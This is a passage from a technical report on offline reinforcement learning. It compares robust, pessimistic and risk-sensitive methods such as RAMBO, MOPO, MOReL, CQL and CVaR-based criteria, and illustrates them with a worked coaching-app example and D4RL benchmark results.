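
If the app allows only for winter, it still relies on the results of five phone calls. Allowing only for estimation error gives the right choice in this case, but the guaranteed success rate is too high. The guarantee also becomes less accurate for winter as the log grows. With 5,000 messages and the same 60% success rate, the lower end would rise to 0.59, although the winter rate could be 0.50.

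*Distributionally Robust Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Near-Optimal Sample Complexity* (Shi and Chi, 2022) combines robustness and pessimism in a single recursion. The algorithm applies the robust Bellman equation with a KL set of radius σ around the observed frequencies, then subtracts a penalty proportional to (H/σ)/√(N·p_min), where H is the number of steps, N is the number of records of the state-action pair, and p_min is the smallest non-zero frequency among its next states. The penalty shrinks as N grows, while σ stays fixed. Rare next states matter because they can be much more likely under the worst-case model, and their original probabilities are hard to estimate from the data. If N is zero, the penalty equals the largest possible return, so an untried action gets a value of zero.

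The data requirements are also stricter than in ordinary offline learning, because the dataset has to cover the states that the robust policy would reach in any environment in the set. If many users would lapse in a bad winter, the summer log needs to include enough lapsed users to estimate what works for them.

Shi and Chi prove that their algorithm comes within ε of the best worst-case return with on the order of S·C·H⁵/(P_min·σ²·ε²) records. S is the number of states, C is a coverage coefficient for the robust policy across the whole set, and P_min is the smallest positive transition probability under the policy in the original environment. They also prove that, when σ is at most about 1/H, any algorithm needs at least about S·C·H⁴/ε² records in the hardest environments.

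For an app with eight states, a thirty-day programme, C = 2, P_min = 0.05, σ = 1/30 and an allowed error of 10% of the maximum return, the lower bound is about 1.4 million daily records and the upper bound about 780 billion, ignoring constants and logarithms. Part of this data requirement comes from letting the transition model differ from day to day. The upper bound also grows without limit as σ approaches zero. It must be very loose there, because at σ = 0 the problem is ordinary offline learning. These results show which quantities make the problem harder, but they give no assurance about a policy trained on 55 records.

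Blanchet and colleagues extend the theory beyond tables of states to other models, including those based on neural networks. For the problem classes they analyse, the shortfall in worst-case return shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of recorded trajectories, provided coverage is adequate.

### RAMBO: training the model against the policy

Keeping a separate uncertainty set for each state-action pair is impractical when states are continuous. *RAMBO-RL* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2022) starts from a single constraint on the whole model. A model belongs to the uncertainty set if its squared total variation distance from the best-fitting model, averaged over the dataset, is at most ξ.

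In the app, applying the whole allowance to one action can lower its success rate by √(C_π ξ), where C_π is the coverage coefficient, 1.1 for messages and 11 for calls. With ξ = 0.01, the observed rates of 0.60 and 0.80 fall to 0.50 and 0.47, so messages again have the higher worst-case rate. Rare actions get wider sets without anyone estimating their uncertainty, and an action that never occurs in the data has no constraint.

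The algorithm, RAMBO, searches for the worst model by gradient descent. It begins by fitting an ensemble of neural networks to the data in the usual way. It then alternates between two updates. The first simulates short trajectories of two or five steps from recorded states, and improves the policy using these and the real data. The second changes the model so as to reduce

λ·V − (average log-likelihood of the recorded transitions),

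where V is the current policy's estimated value in the model. If a simulated next state turns out better than expected, the update makes it less likely, and if it turns out worse, more likely. Where there are records, the likelihood term keeps the model close to them. Elsewhere there is nothing to oppose the λ·V term, so predictions drift towards bad outcomes.

This replaces the constraint with a fixed weight λ, so the trained model is not guaranteed to stay within any particular bound ξ. Gradient descent may also fail to find the worst model. The guarantee that motivates RAMBO, a lower bound on the true return, applies to the exact problem but not to the algorithm.

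On twelve D4RL datasets of simulated running and hopping robots, RAMBO averaged 68.9, compared with 64.4 for the next best method. Without the adversarial updates, RAMBO averaged 57.9. The 68.9 average uses the best of three settings for each dataset, chosen by testing them in the real simulator, which an offline learner could not do. Choosing the setting from the training run alone gave an average of 65.5. On some datasets, the best setting had λ = 0.

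RAMBO did worst on partly expert data and in mazes. On the three datasets that mix expert and mediocre behaviour, it averaged 82, against 102 for CQL, which uses no transition model. In six maze tasks it averaged 11, against 63 for the best method without a transition model. Rigter and colleagues suggest that policies trained in a learned model may be too aggressive and run into walls, which is surprising for a method that optimises for the worst case. RAMBO's headline result is now mainly of historical interest, since later methods such as MC-ETM and PhyB have higher averages on D4RL.

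### Less extreme worst cases

The standard objection to robust MDPs is that they give up performance in nearly every plausible environment to improve it in a very unlikely one. The simplest response is to use smaller uncertainty sets, either by accepting a lower confidence level or by choosing a shape that fits the statistics better. Nilim and El Ghaoui warn against giving each transition probability its own interval, because the resulting sets describe statistical uncertainty poorly and can make policies very conservative. But even a well-shaped set still allows all eight success rates to be low at once if it is rectangular.

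One way to limit this is to cap the number of transition probabilities that can deviate from their estimates, an approach Rigter describes under the name "lightning does not strike twice". If at most two of the eight success rates can fall to 0.42 while the rest stay at 0.71, the worst-case average is 0.64. With three, it is 0.60. The 5th percentile of the average, 0.62, is between these, so a small cap gives a worst case much closer to the actual uncertainty than the rectangular value of 0.42. Choosing the cap takes judgement, and a cap of two would be too optimistic if a single cause, such as a badly trained coach, could lower all eight rates together.

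A finite list of complete models, for example a sample from the posterior, can represent such common causes. Each model on the list is coherent, so if low success rates tend to occur together, they do so in the sample. But the list is no longer rectangular, which rules out the backward recursion and makes the computation much harder. The degree of caution also depends on the length of the list. The worst of twenty draws lies on average near the 5th percentile of a policy's return, and the worst of a thousand near the 0.1th, so a faster computer would produce a more timid policy. (Optimising a chosen percentile instead avoids this.)

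Minimax regret keeps the same set of plausible models but changes the objective. A policy's regret in a model is the gap between its expected return and the best possible in that model, and the aim is to minimise the largest regret across the set. In the app, with the same 90% intervals as before, the largest regret for messages is about 0.45, when messages work at the bottom of their range and calls at the top. The largest regret for calls is about 0.29, in the opposite case. Calls are therefore the better choice under minimax regret, although messages had the better worst-case return. Rigter regards minimax regret as less conservative because a policy has to be close to optimal in every model, not merely tolerable in the worst one. It is also harder to optimise when the transition model is uncertain. The exact method he reviews does not scale to large problems, and a faster approximation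 based on dynamic programming often gives poor solutions.

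## Penalising actions the data say little about

Subtracting a penalty from uncertain actions is a simpler form of caution than searching for the worst model. The algorithm keeps its best estimate of the environment and lowers each action's estimated reward or value by an amount that grows with the uncertainty about it:

penalised value = estimate − λ × uncertainty.

The multiplier λ sets how cautious the algorithm is. With λ = 0, the algorithm uses its estimates without penalising uncertainty. A negative λ would favour uncertain actions, which is how many online algorithms explore.

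For the coaching app, the estimate can be the posterior mean and the uncertainty can be the posterior standard deviation, which is 0.07 for messages and 0.16 for calls.

| λ | Message | Call | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.71 | Call |
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.55 | Call |
| 1.28 | 0.51 | 0.51 | Tie |
| 2 | 0.46 | 0.39 | Message |

At λ = 0, calls lead messages by 0.118. Each unit of λ reduces that lead by 0.092, so the preference switches to messages at λ ≈ 1.28. A company would therefore phone everybody at λ = 1 and nobody at λ = 1.5. All five calls went to one user, so if users differ, 0.16 understates the uncertainty about phoning anyone else, and the switch should come at a smaller λ.

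### A soft worst case

For a single decision, this rule is the same as the worst-case rule. If the plausible success rates run from λ standard deviations below the mean to λ above it, the lowest is the penalised value. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, therefore treat "pessimistic" and "distributionally robust" as names for the same choice.

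The two rules differ over several steps. The worst case over a total variation set subtracts an amount proportional to the difference in value between the best and worst next states an action can lead to, whereas a penalty with a fixed multiplier has to use the largest difference between any two states. Suppose values range from 0 to 10, γ is 0.9 and the radius is 0.20, but an action can only lead to states with values between 8 and 10. The worst case subtracts 0.9 × 0.20 × 2, or 0.36, while the fixed penalty subtracts 0.9 × 0.20 × 10, or 1.8. The penalised value is therefore a lower bound on the worst-case value, and it is easier to compute but often much lower.

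A penalty can also soften the worst case by replacing the boundary of the uncertainty set with a price. Nature may then choose any distribution p for the next state, but pays τ for each unit of KL divergence from the estimate p̂. The resulting value has a closed form:

min_p [ Σ p(s′)V(s′) + τ·D(p‖p̂) ] = −τ ln Σ p̂(s′)e^(−V(s′)/τ).

For large τ, this is roughly the mean of V minus its variance divided by 2τ. In the earlier example, a call led to states worth 10, 6 and 0 with estimated probabilities 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. With τ = 10, nature raises the probability of the worst state to 0.36, and the value falls from 6.8 to 6.0. τ has to rise with the number of records if the penalty for changing the probabilities is to reflect lack of data. RAMBO makes a similar trade-off between lowering the value and keeping the recorded transitions likely.

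### Penalties inside a learned model

MOPO fits an ensemble of models, then simulates the current policy for a few steps from states in the dataset. It subtracts the penalty λu(s, a) from every predicted reward, where u is the largest standard deviation that any member predicts. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm improves the policy on a mixture of real and simulated steps, and the new policy generates the next round of simulations. Because values add up future rewards, an action with a predictable outcome still loses value if it leads towards states where the model's predictions are uncertain.

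*MOPO* derives this penalty from an identity for the gap between a policy's return in the model and its true return. The gap equals the discounted sum, over the steps the policy takes in the model, of γ times the model's error in the expected value of the next state. If λu is at least as large as that error everywhere, the penalised return cannot exceed the true return.

A penalty large enough to guarantee this would usually be much larger than the rewards. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, two states can differ in value by up to 100, so a total variation error of 0.05 requires a penalty of about 5 on a single step. In practice, the user chooses λ, and the predicted standard deviation replaces the error. The paper states that this estimator has no theoretical guarantee.

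Penalising these actions still often helps. On twelve D4RL datasets, MOPO averaged about 37, compared with 24 for MBPO, the online algorithm it modifies. But on Hopper data that mixed expert and mediocre behaviour, MOPO scored 24, while MBPO scored 56 without any penalty and imitating the recorded actions scored 112.

The best argument for penalising a model rather than staying close to the recorded behaviour comes from a task where that behaviour had a different goal. The data came from a HalfCheetah learning to run, but the new policy was rewarded for jumping while it ran. The best recorded trajectory scored 1,809 under the new reward. MOPO scored 4,017, MBPO 2,971, and the best method without a transition model 1,070.

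*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) replaces the graded penalty with a threshold. The method trains four models and finds the largest gap between any two of their predictions for each state and action. If the gap exceeds the threshold, the pair counts as unknown, and taking that action in the simulation leads to an artificial state called HALT. This state is absorbing, meaning that the simulation never leaves it, and every further step there gives a reward of −κ. The model and rewards are otherwise unchanged. The method then finds a good policy for this altered MDP.

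With κ = 1 and γ = 0.9, entering HALT is worth −10. A single phone call in a state with no recorded calls would therefore end the simulated programme with this penalty, even if the user would have been back in a familiar state the next day. MOPO would penalise only that step and let the simulation continue, which *MOPO* presents as an advantage of a soft penalty. MOReL can also be too lenient, because it doesn't penalise errors just below its threshold, so a policy can still exploit them.

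Kidambi and colleagues prove a bound on the loss relative to the optimal policy, and it has two main parts. The first is proportional to γ^T, averaged over runs, where T is the step at which the optimal policy first takes an unknown action. With γ = 0.9, a first unknown action on day 30 has 4% of the weight of one at the start. The second part is proportional to α, the largest model error among the known state-action pairs. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between −R and R, its coefficient is about 200 times the largest possible difference between two returns, so the bound is informative only if α is below about 0.005. By the concentration bound used earlier, getting α that low would take about 170,000 records of each state-action pair in the eight-state app.

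The experiments give a better reason to use MOReL. Its average score on twelve D4RL datasets was 64, compared with 37 for MOPO. Without the HALT state, MOReL initially did about as well as several established model-free methods, but after a few hundred updates its performance in Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d could fall quickly, as expected if the policy was exploiting the model. With the HALT state, learning was much steadier, and the return in the altered MDP never rose far above the return in the real simulator.

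### Lowering values without measuring uncertainty

MOPO and MOReL are only as good as their uncertainty estimates, and ensembles can agree on a wrong prediction. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the problem by doing without an estimate. Their method, CQL, learns Q(s, a), the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. Training minimises

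α × (average Q of the policy's actions − average Q of the recorded actions) + ½ × (average squared prediction error).

Both averages in the first term use states from the dataset. The term lowers the values of actions that the policy favours and raises those of actions that the behaviour policy took. If the two policies act alike, the changes cancel.

In the one-day version of the app, the minimum is easy to find. Let π(a) be the policy's probability of choosing action a, and β(a) the share of the log in which that action occurs. Then

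Q(a) = observed success rate − α × (π(a)/β(a) − 1).

For the policy "always call", the ratio π/β is 11, the coverage coefficient from the start of the report. Calls then have the value 0.80 − 10α and messages 0.60 + α, so messages have the higher value once α exceeds 0.018. But if the policy switches to messages, the penalty moves to messages too, and calls have the higher value again, at 0.80 + α. The values settle only when the policy mixes the two actions, calling on 26% of days for α = 0.1 and on 11% for α = 1. As α grows further, the share of calls approaches 9%, the rate in the log. A large α in CQL therefore reproduces the behaviour policy, whereas a large λ in the earlier rule selects the best-documented action.

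The formula also depends on the proportions of actions in the log, not the number of records. A log a hundred times longer with the same mix of actions would incur the same penalty, although its estimates would be about ten times more precise. Kumar and colleagues prove that a large enough α makes the policy's estimated value a lower bound on its true value, and that the α required falls as records accumulate. Anyone using CQL must therefore still judge how uncertain the estimates are when choosing α. The guarantee covers only the policy's average value in each state, so the estimated value of an individual action can still be too high, as with messages at 0.60 + α.

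CQL trains its values only at recorded states. *COMBO* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) extends the same idea to simulated states. It fits a transition model, simulates the current policy, lowers the values of state-action pairs from the simulation and raises those of recorded pairs. The squared error includes predictions for both kinds of state. Pairs that are common in simulation but rare in the data end up with low values, and COMBO does not need to estimate the model's error for them. However, it also lowers the values of rare pairs that the model predicts accurately.

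Yu and colleagues chose this design after finding that uncertainty estimates were inaccurate on tasks requiring unfamiliar behaviour. They report that it scored highest on nine of twelve D4RL datasets. *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats elements of the three model-based methods (MOReL's altered MDP, MOPO's penalty and COMBO's policy update) as parts that a single algorithm can combine.

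Lowering the estimates too much can erase the benefit of learning. CQL updates each value using one recorded reward plus an estimate of all later rewards, and that estimate already includes the effect of earlier penalties. Kim and Oh (2026), in *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use longer stretches of recorded trajectories in each update, so that more of the value comes from recorded rewards. (The λ in the title controls the length of these stretches and is unrelated to the penalty's multiplier.) This pulls the estimates towards the value of the behaviour policy. Kim and Oh report that their method is less prone to excessive pessimism and scores consistently higher on D4RL than one-step methods.

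### What a valid penalty guarantees

*Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) proves the central theorem about penalties. Its algorithm, pessimistic value iteration, works backwards from the last step, like ordinary value iteration. For each state and action, it estimates the reward plus the value of the next state, subtracts a penalty Γ, and clips the result to the range of possible returns. In each state, it then chooses the action with the highest resulting value. Other papers call this lower-confidence-bound value iteration, because the estimate minus Γ is a lower confidence bound.

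Suppose that Γ is at least as large as the estimation error for every state, action and step. Then the learned policy's loss relative to the optimal policy π* satisfies

J(π*) − J(learned policy) ≤ 2 × (total penalty that π* is expected to accumulate along its path).

A single decision shows where the factor of two comes from. The chosen action's true value is at least its penalised value, because the penalty is at least as large as the estimation error. Its penalised value is at least that of the best action, because the algorithm chooses the action with the highest penalised value. The best action's penalised value is at most two penalties below its true value, because the estimate can be too low by up to one penalty and the algorithm then subtracts another.

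In the app, Hoeffding's inequality bounded the error at 0.19 for messages and 0.61 for calls. Subtracting these bounds as penalties gives messages a score of 0.41 and calls 0.19, so the app sends messages. If messages are the better action, the theorem limits the loss to 0.38 for any log with these counts. If calls are better, the limit is 1.22, which is useless because success rates differ by at most 1.

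The first step of that argument fails for a rule that takes the estimates at face value, because the action it chooses may be much worse than its estimate. The rule's loss can be as large as the error for the best action plus the error for the chosen one. If messages are better, this bound is 0.19 + 0.61 = 0.80. Jin and colleagues call the extra term spurious correlation. Like model exploitation, it comes from selecting for errors that make an option look better than it is.

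The pessimistic bound includes penalties only for actions on the optimal policy's path, so the data need to cover only that path, a condition theorists call single-policy coverage. If messages are better, the relevant coverage coefficient in the app is 1.1, rather than the 11 that applies to algorithms that use their estimates without a penalty. In the twenty-day problem with more than a million paths, a log that repeats one good path many times is enough, however few of the others it contains.

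The covered policy need not be optimal. *MOPO* proves a similar bound against any comparison policy, but adds up the penalties along the path that policy takes in the learned model. One natural comparison is the behaviour policy. The penalties along its path should be small, so the learned policy should do at least nearly as well as the people or programs that produced the data. *Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration* (Liu, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020) instead compares against policies that stay within the explored states and actions. In certain settings, its conservative updates find approximately the best of these policies.

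Bad behaviour in the data does no harm if good behaviour also appears often enough, but pessimism cannot make up for good behaviour that is missing. Kidambi and colleagues trained MOReL on two HalfCheetah datasets of equal size. It reached a return of 6,028 with data from a partly trained policy and 2,698 with data from an untrained one. They also proved that if the optimal policy visits state-action pairs absent from the data, in some environments every offline algorithm falls short of the optimal return, and more data of the same kind would not help.

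The number of records required is still large. Jin and colleagues study linear MDPs, in which transitions and expected rewards are linear in d known features of the state and action. If the data cover the optimal policy well, the loss shrinks as d^(3/2)·H²/√K, where H is the number of steps and K the number of recorded trajectories. This matches the best possible rate except for factors of d and H, which matter in practice. With eight states and two actions, a table is a linear MDP with sixteen features. For a thirty-day programme and an allowed loss of 10% of the maximum return, the formula gives about 370 million users, or 11 billion daily records, ignoring constants and logarithms. Shi and Chi's lower bound for the same app was 1.4 million daily records, but it applies to very small uncertainty sets, where the problem is close to ordinary offline learning.

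The theorem relaxes the requirements on the data, but it needs the penalty to be valid even for actions that rarely occur there. A penalty based on counts can meet this condition, though the bounds are wide. Without the missing data, nobody can check whether a penalty based on a neural-network ensemble meets it.

### Whether pessimism is optimal

Jin and colleagues conclude that pessimism is minimax optimal for linear MDPs up to those factors, meaning that no algorithm has a substantially better worst-case guarantee. Xiao and colleagues challenge the inference that people should therefore prefer it. They consider one decision among k actions, with a fixed number of records nᵢ for each, and study every rule that picks the highest value of

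observed mean + a/√nᵢ.

The rule is pessimistic when *a* is negative, greedy when *a* is zero, and optimistic when *a* is positive, in which case it favours actions with few records. The performance measure is regret, the expected shortfall from the best action. Every rule has regret at least on the order of 1/√n_min in some environment, where n_min is the number of records of the least-tried action. All three kinds of rule achieve this rate up to a logarithmic factor, as long as *a* is not too extreme.

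This happens because a pessimist does worst in an environment where the rarely tried action is excellent, while an optimist does worst in one where that action is poor. The two mistakes are about equally bad, and more records of the other actions don't reduce either one.

The app example shows the same trade-off. Suppose messages work 60% of the time and we keep their existing log. If we have five records of another action, we switch to it after four or five successes with λ = 0, but only after five with λ = 1.5. The table gives the loss in success rate, averaged over the possible results of those five records.

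| True situation | λ = 0 | λ = 1.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Calls work 90% of the time | 0.024 | 0.123 |
| Calls work 30% of the time | 0.009 | 0.001 |
| Instead of calls, ten kinds of contact that each work 50% of the time | 0.087 | 0.027 |

When there is only one alternative, caution loses more in the first situation than it gains in the second, but it helps overall when there are ten poor alternatives, because one of them will probably look good in the data by chance.

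Xiao and colleagues find the same dependence on the number of actions. Pessimism does well if at least one good action has many records. The condition for optimism is stricter. Every action worse than some good one must have many records, or a bad action could look promising only because little is known about it. If five of ten actions, chosen at random, are well recorded, the pessimistic rule has a lower regret bound than the optimistic rule in at least 99.6% of cases. If one of two actions is well recorded, this is guaranteed in only half of cases. These results compare upper bounds, which may not rank the rules correctly, but in simulations too, pessimism became the best of the three rules in nearly all the sampled problems as the number of actions grew.

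The paper proves that for any algorithm, there are environments where its regret is arbitrarily many times that of some other algorithm with a good worst-case guarantee. The proof uses two mirror-image environments that no algorithm can reliably tell apart using the data. Favouring one action reduces regret in the first environment but increases it in the second.

These findings are consistent with the theorem of Jin and colleagues because the two papers measure performance differently. Jin and colleagues' lower bound divides the loss by the uncertainty along the optimal policy's path, so a large loss counts for less when the data contain little information about the optimal policy. Xiao and colleagues also consider a similar weighting in their own setting. They show that when regret is divided by the difficulty of estimating the best action's value, pessimism is optimal up to a logarithmic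 factor, while the greedy and optimistic rules can be arbitrarily worse.

This weighting discounts exactly the cases in which pessimism fails, where a good action rarely appears in the data. It therefore explains where pessimism does well, but does not prove that those cases matter most. A defender of pessimism can argue that the weighting is fair because it is unreasonable to expect an algorithm to find a good action from so little data, but an optimistic rule sometimes would find it.

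Another defence of pessimism is that a valid penalty gives a figure that the policy's true expected return will probably exceed, whereas the greedy rule's estimate tends to be too high. A hospital deciding whether to adopt a new policy may care more about that figure than about average regret. Xiao and colleagues also cite axioms by Gilboa and Schmeidler under which a decision maker averse to uncertainty ranks options by their worst case. This justifies pessimism only for people who have those preferences.

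How well pessimism works therefore depends largely on why some actions are rare in the data. If doctors seldom use a treatment because they have seen it fail, its rarity is evidence against it, and a pessimistic rule makes use of their judgement. But if the app's owners made only five calls because coaches are expensive, the rarity is not evidence of how well calls work. A pessimistic policy trained on that log would send only messages, so the next log would contain no calls. Some recent algorithms, including NEUBAY, drop the penalty.

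## Risk measures applied to the set of plausible models

An algorithm that averages over the posterior will choose a policy with a serious chance of a bad outcome if its mean return is slightly higher, while a worst-case rule's choice can depend entirely on one implausible model. Risk measures provide a range of criteria between these two. A policy π has an expected return J(π, T) under each transition model T, so the posterior over models gives a distribution of expected returns. A risk measure reduces that distribution to one number, which the algorithm tries to maximize over policies.

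J averages over the randomness of individual runs, so the spread of its distribution reflects only epistemic uncertainty. In the coaching app, J is an action's success rate, and its distribution is Beta(31, 21) for messages and Beta(5, 2) for calls.

### The percentile criterion

Value at risk (VaR) at the 5% level is the 5th percentile of the distribution. The percentile criterion, which Delage and Mannor studied for MDPs in 2010, selects the policy with the highest VaR. For a level β, it looks for the policy π and the largest number y such that

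P[ J(π, T) ≥ y ] ≥ 1 − β,

where the probability comes from the posterior. The guarantee is that, given the prior and the data, the policy's true expected return is at least y with probability at least 1 − β.

At the 5% level, y is 0.48 for messages and 0.42 for calls. These are the lower ends of the 90% intervals, so with one unknown number per action, the percentile criterion gives the same value as the worst case over the interval. The two differ when a return depends on several unknown numbers. In the earlier example with eight separate success rates, the percentile criterion uses the 5th percentile of their average, 0.62, instead of the rectangular worst case of 0.42.

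Lobo, Ghavamzadeh and Petrik (2020), in *Soft-Robust Algorithms for Batch Reinforcement Learning*, object that the criterion ignores the mean and everything below the percentile. A policy that does slightly badly in its worst 5% of models can score the same as one that fails catastrophically in its own worst 5%. VaR is also non-convex, which makes it hard to optimise and can penalise hedging. Suppose two new exercise programmes each have an independent 4% chance of being useless, and otherwise always work. If the app gives every user the same programme, the 5th percentile of the success rate is 1. If it gives each programme to half its users, there is a 7.8% chance that at least one is useless, and the 5th percentile falls to 0.5, so the percentile criterion favours using only one programme.

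### Averaging over the bad tail

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) avoids this by averaging the returns in the worst fraction β of the distribution. An equivalent definition, which is easier to optimise, is

CVaR_β[J] = max_b ( b − E[max(b − J, 0)]/β ),

where the maximum occurs when b is the VaR. At the 5% level, either programme alone has a CVaR of 0.20, since four fifths of its worst 5% is total failure. Splitting the users gives 0.48. (Papers differ in notation, and some write the worst 5% as level 0.95.)

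In the coaching app, the choice between messages and calls depends on both the measure and the level:

| Level | VaR, messages | VaR, calls | CVaR, messages | CVaR, calls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| 10% | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| 20% | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| 30% | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.59 |

The preferred option changes from messages to calls at a level of about 13% under VaR and about 30% under CVaR. At 100%, CVaR is the posterior mean, which is 0.71 for calls and 0.60 for messages. CVaR is more cautious than VaR at any given level because it averages all the values below the VaR.

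These measures are closely related to the penalties of the previous section. If the posterior is normal, VaR and CVaR at 5% are the mean minus 1.64 and 2.06 standard deviations, respectively. A multiplier λ on the posterior standard deviation therefore corresponds to a level of VaR and a level of CVaR, though the correspondence is only rough when the posterior is as skewed as the one for calls.

The soft-robust criterion of Lobo and colleagues combines CVaR with the mean:

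(1 − w) × mean + w × CVaR.

With CVaR at the 5% level, the app makes calls when w is below about 0.52 and sends messages when it is above. Two settings now control how cautious the app is. The CVaR level determines which models count as bad, and w determines how much weight those models get.

Entropic risk has no cut-off. It is defined as

−τ ln E[ e^(−J/τ) ],

and gives bad models exponentially more influence than good ones. It approaches the mean as τ grows and the worst case as τ approaches zero. The app switches from calls to messages when τ falls below about 0.11. That number has no direct interpretation as a probability, so τ is harder to choose than a level. It also depends on the units, because counting rewards in cents instead of dollars requires a τ a hundred times larger.

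*Robust Bayesian Dynamic Programming for On-policy Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Han, He and Liu, 2026) restricts its framework to coherent risk measures. Coherence requires, among other conditions, that multiplying every return by a positive constant multiplies the risk by the same constant, and that the risk of two returns added together is never greater than the sum of their separate risks. CVaR meets all the conditions, but entropic risk fails the first of these two and VaR fails the second.

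### A worst case over weights

Every coherent risk measure is also a worst case, taken over probability distributions on the models rather than over individual models. CVaR is the lowest average return under any distribution that gives each model at most 1/β times its posterior weight. Mathematicians call this the dual form.

At the 5% level, nature can multiply a model's weight by up to twenty. With twenty equally likely models, it can put all the weight on the worst one, but with a thousand it must spread the weight over the worst fifty. A model with a posterior probability of 0.1% can never have more than 2% of the weight, however poor its returns. This cap avoids the problem with optimising for the worst model in a sample, where drawing more models from the same posterior made the policy more cautious.

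For the soft-robust criterion, Lobo and colleagues show that nature must also leave each model at least a fraction 1 − w of its posterior weight. With w = 0.5, a 5% level and twenty equally likely models, the worst model gets 52.5% of the weight and the others get 2.5% each. Entropic risk replaces these limits with a penalty set by τ, as in the soft worst case of the previous section, but nature here changes the probabilities of whole models rather than of next states.

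### Computing a soft-robust policy

Finding the best policy is NP-hard under both the percentile and the soft-robust criterion. The soft-robust problem is NP-hard even when w = 0, where the criterion is just the average over models, so the difficulty comes from requiring one policy to serve several models, not from the risk measure. Each model on its own is an ordinary MDP that value iteration can solve. But an action that is good in one model may be bad in another, and how much this matters in a given state depends on how often each model leads to that state.

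Lobo and colleagues propose two algorithms. SR-MILP samples complete models from the posterior and finds the best deterministic policy for all of them together. Its variables represent how often the policy would take each action in each state under each model. A binary variable for each state-action pair makes the policy choose the same action in a given state under every model. The search soon becomes impractical, since a problem with 51 states, 5 actions and 100 models needs 25,500 frequency variables and 255 binary variables.

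The other algorithm, SRVI, makes two approximations to get a recursion. It first combines the weighted models into one average model and calculates the return in that model, instead of averaging the returns. This can change the result a lot. If a user stays active each day with probability 0.5 in one model and 0.9 in another, the expected active spell is 2 days in the first and 10 in the second, an average of 6. With the average probability, 0.7, it is only 3.3 days. SRVI then allows the worst-case weights to differ between states, which makes the uncertainty set rectangular and allows a robust Bellman equation.

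The paper bounds the loss from both steps. Averaging the models causes no loss if a policy visits each state equally often under all of them, and using separate weights causes none if the models have the same order from best to worst for every state and action. Neither condition is likely to hold exactly. For example, lapsed users may find calls annoying in the same model where active users respond well to them.

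The first experiment used a simulated farm with 51 levels of pest population and five pesticide choices. The researchers took 300 transitions from a single growing episode, fitted a population model and drew 100 samples from its posterior. They set w = 0.5 and measured CVaR over the worst 30% of models. The policy that was optimal for the average model had the highest mean profit but also a considerable chance of losing more than $5,000. A policy based on a credible set was safer but had a lower mean profit and still did not account for the worst outcomes. Across a range of settings, the two soft-robust algorithms achieved better combinations of mean and worst-case profit than the older methods.

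These figures describe returns across the posterior, so they measure how well each algorithm optimised its objective if the posterior was right. It was probably not entirely right, because the fitted model assumed exponential growth, while the simulator used logistic growth, which levels off.

In the second experiment, a policy decided each month whether to give a simulated cancer patient chemotherapy. SRVI's policies were trained on 100 posterior models and tested on 50 new ones. For well-chosen values of w, SRVI beat two robust versions of a standard deep learning algorithm on both the mean and the average of the worst 10%. On the training models, raising w improved the bad cases and lowered the mean, as intended. This pattern held only partly on the new models. The worst 10% of 100 models is only ten models, so a policy can overfit to those ten.

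### Optimising the percentile directly

The usual way to approximate the percentile criterion is to construct a credible set that contains the true model with the required probability, then solve the robust MDP over that set. If the set contains 95% of the posterior probability, the policy's worst return within it is a lower bound on the 5th percentile of its return. *Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Lobo, Zick and colleagues, 2024) shows that this bound can be far too low.

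The paper's example has one action with three possible results. Two give a reward of 0.25 and the third gives −1, and the posterior over their probabilities is Dirichlet(10, 10, 1). A credible set with 80% of the posterior probability has to allow for errors in every direction, including shifts in probability between the two results with equal rewards, which enlarge the set without affecting the return. In the worst case, the whole radius goes towards raising the probability of the −1 result from about 0.05 to 0.18, which lowers the expected reward to 0.025. The actual 20th percentile of the expected reward is about 0.15 (the paper gives 0.17).

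The remedy is to take the percentile of the value itself. With Q for the value of an action, the recursion is

V(s) = max_a VaR_β[ Q(s, a) ], where Q(s, a) = Σ p(s′)(r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′))

and p varies over the posterior. The algorithm draws a sample of models, calculates Q under each one, picks the required percentile, and repeats until the values settle. It never constructs an uncertainty set.

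The advantage of this method grows with the number of possible next states, S. With abundant data, any credible set extends further than this method requires in some directions, by a factor of at least √(χ²)/z. Here χ² is the chosen quantile of a chi-squared distribution with S − 1 degrees of freedom, and z is the corresponding quantile of a standard normal distribution. At 95% confidence, the factor is 2.3 for eight states and 5.0 for fifty.

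However, the recursion still treats each state separately, and the guarantee needs a stricter level in each one. To be 95% sure that the calculated values are lower bounds in all eight states of the app, the method has to use the 0.6th percentile in each. With five calls and four successes per state, that percentile is a success rate of 0.27, while the 5th percentile of the average success rate across the eight states is 0.62. The method therefore removes unnecessary caution within a state but not between states. Lobo and colleagues say their main limitation is that the method leaves out correlations between states.

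They compared it with existing methods on three kinds of simulated problem. Riverswim has five positions in a river and two swimming directions. The inventory problem has 30 stock levels and 30 possible orders, and the pest problem has 50 states and five actions. Each score below is the 5th percentile of the expected return across test models drawn from the posterior.

| Method | Riverswim | Inventory | Pests, version 1 | Pests, version 2 |
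| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VaR recursion | 68.5 | 458 | −3,102 | −4,577 |
| Best credible-set method | 67.9 | 454 | −5,290 | −5,408 |
| Maximising the mean | 61.8 | 461 | −3,647 | −6,933 |
| Hoeffding bounds | 51.5 | 0 | −8,648 | −9,127 |

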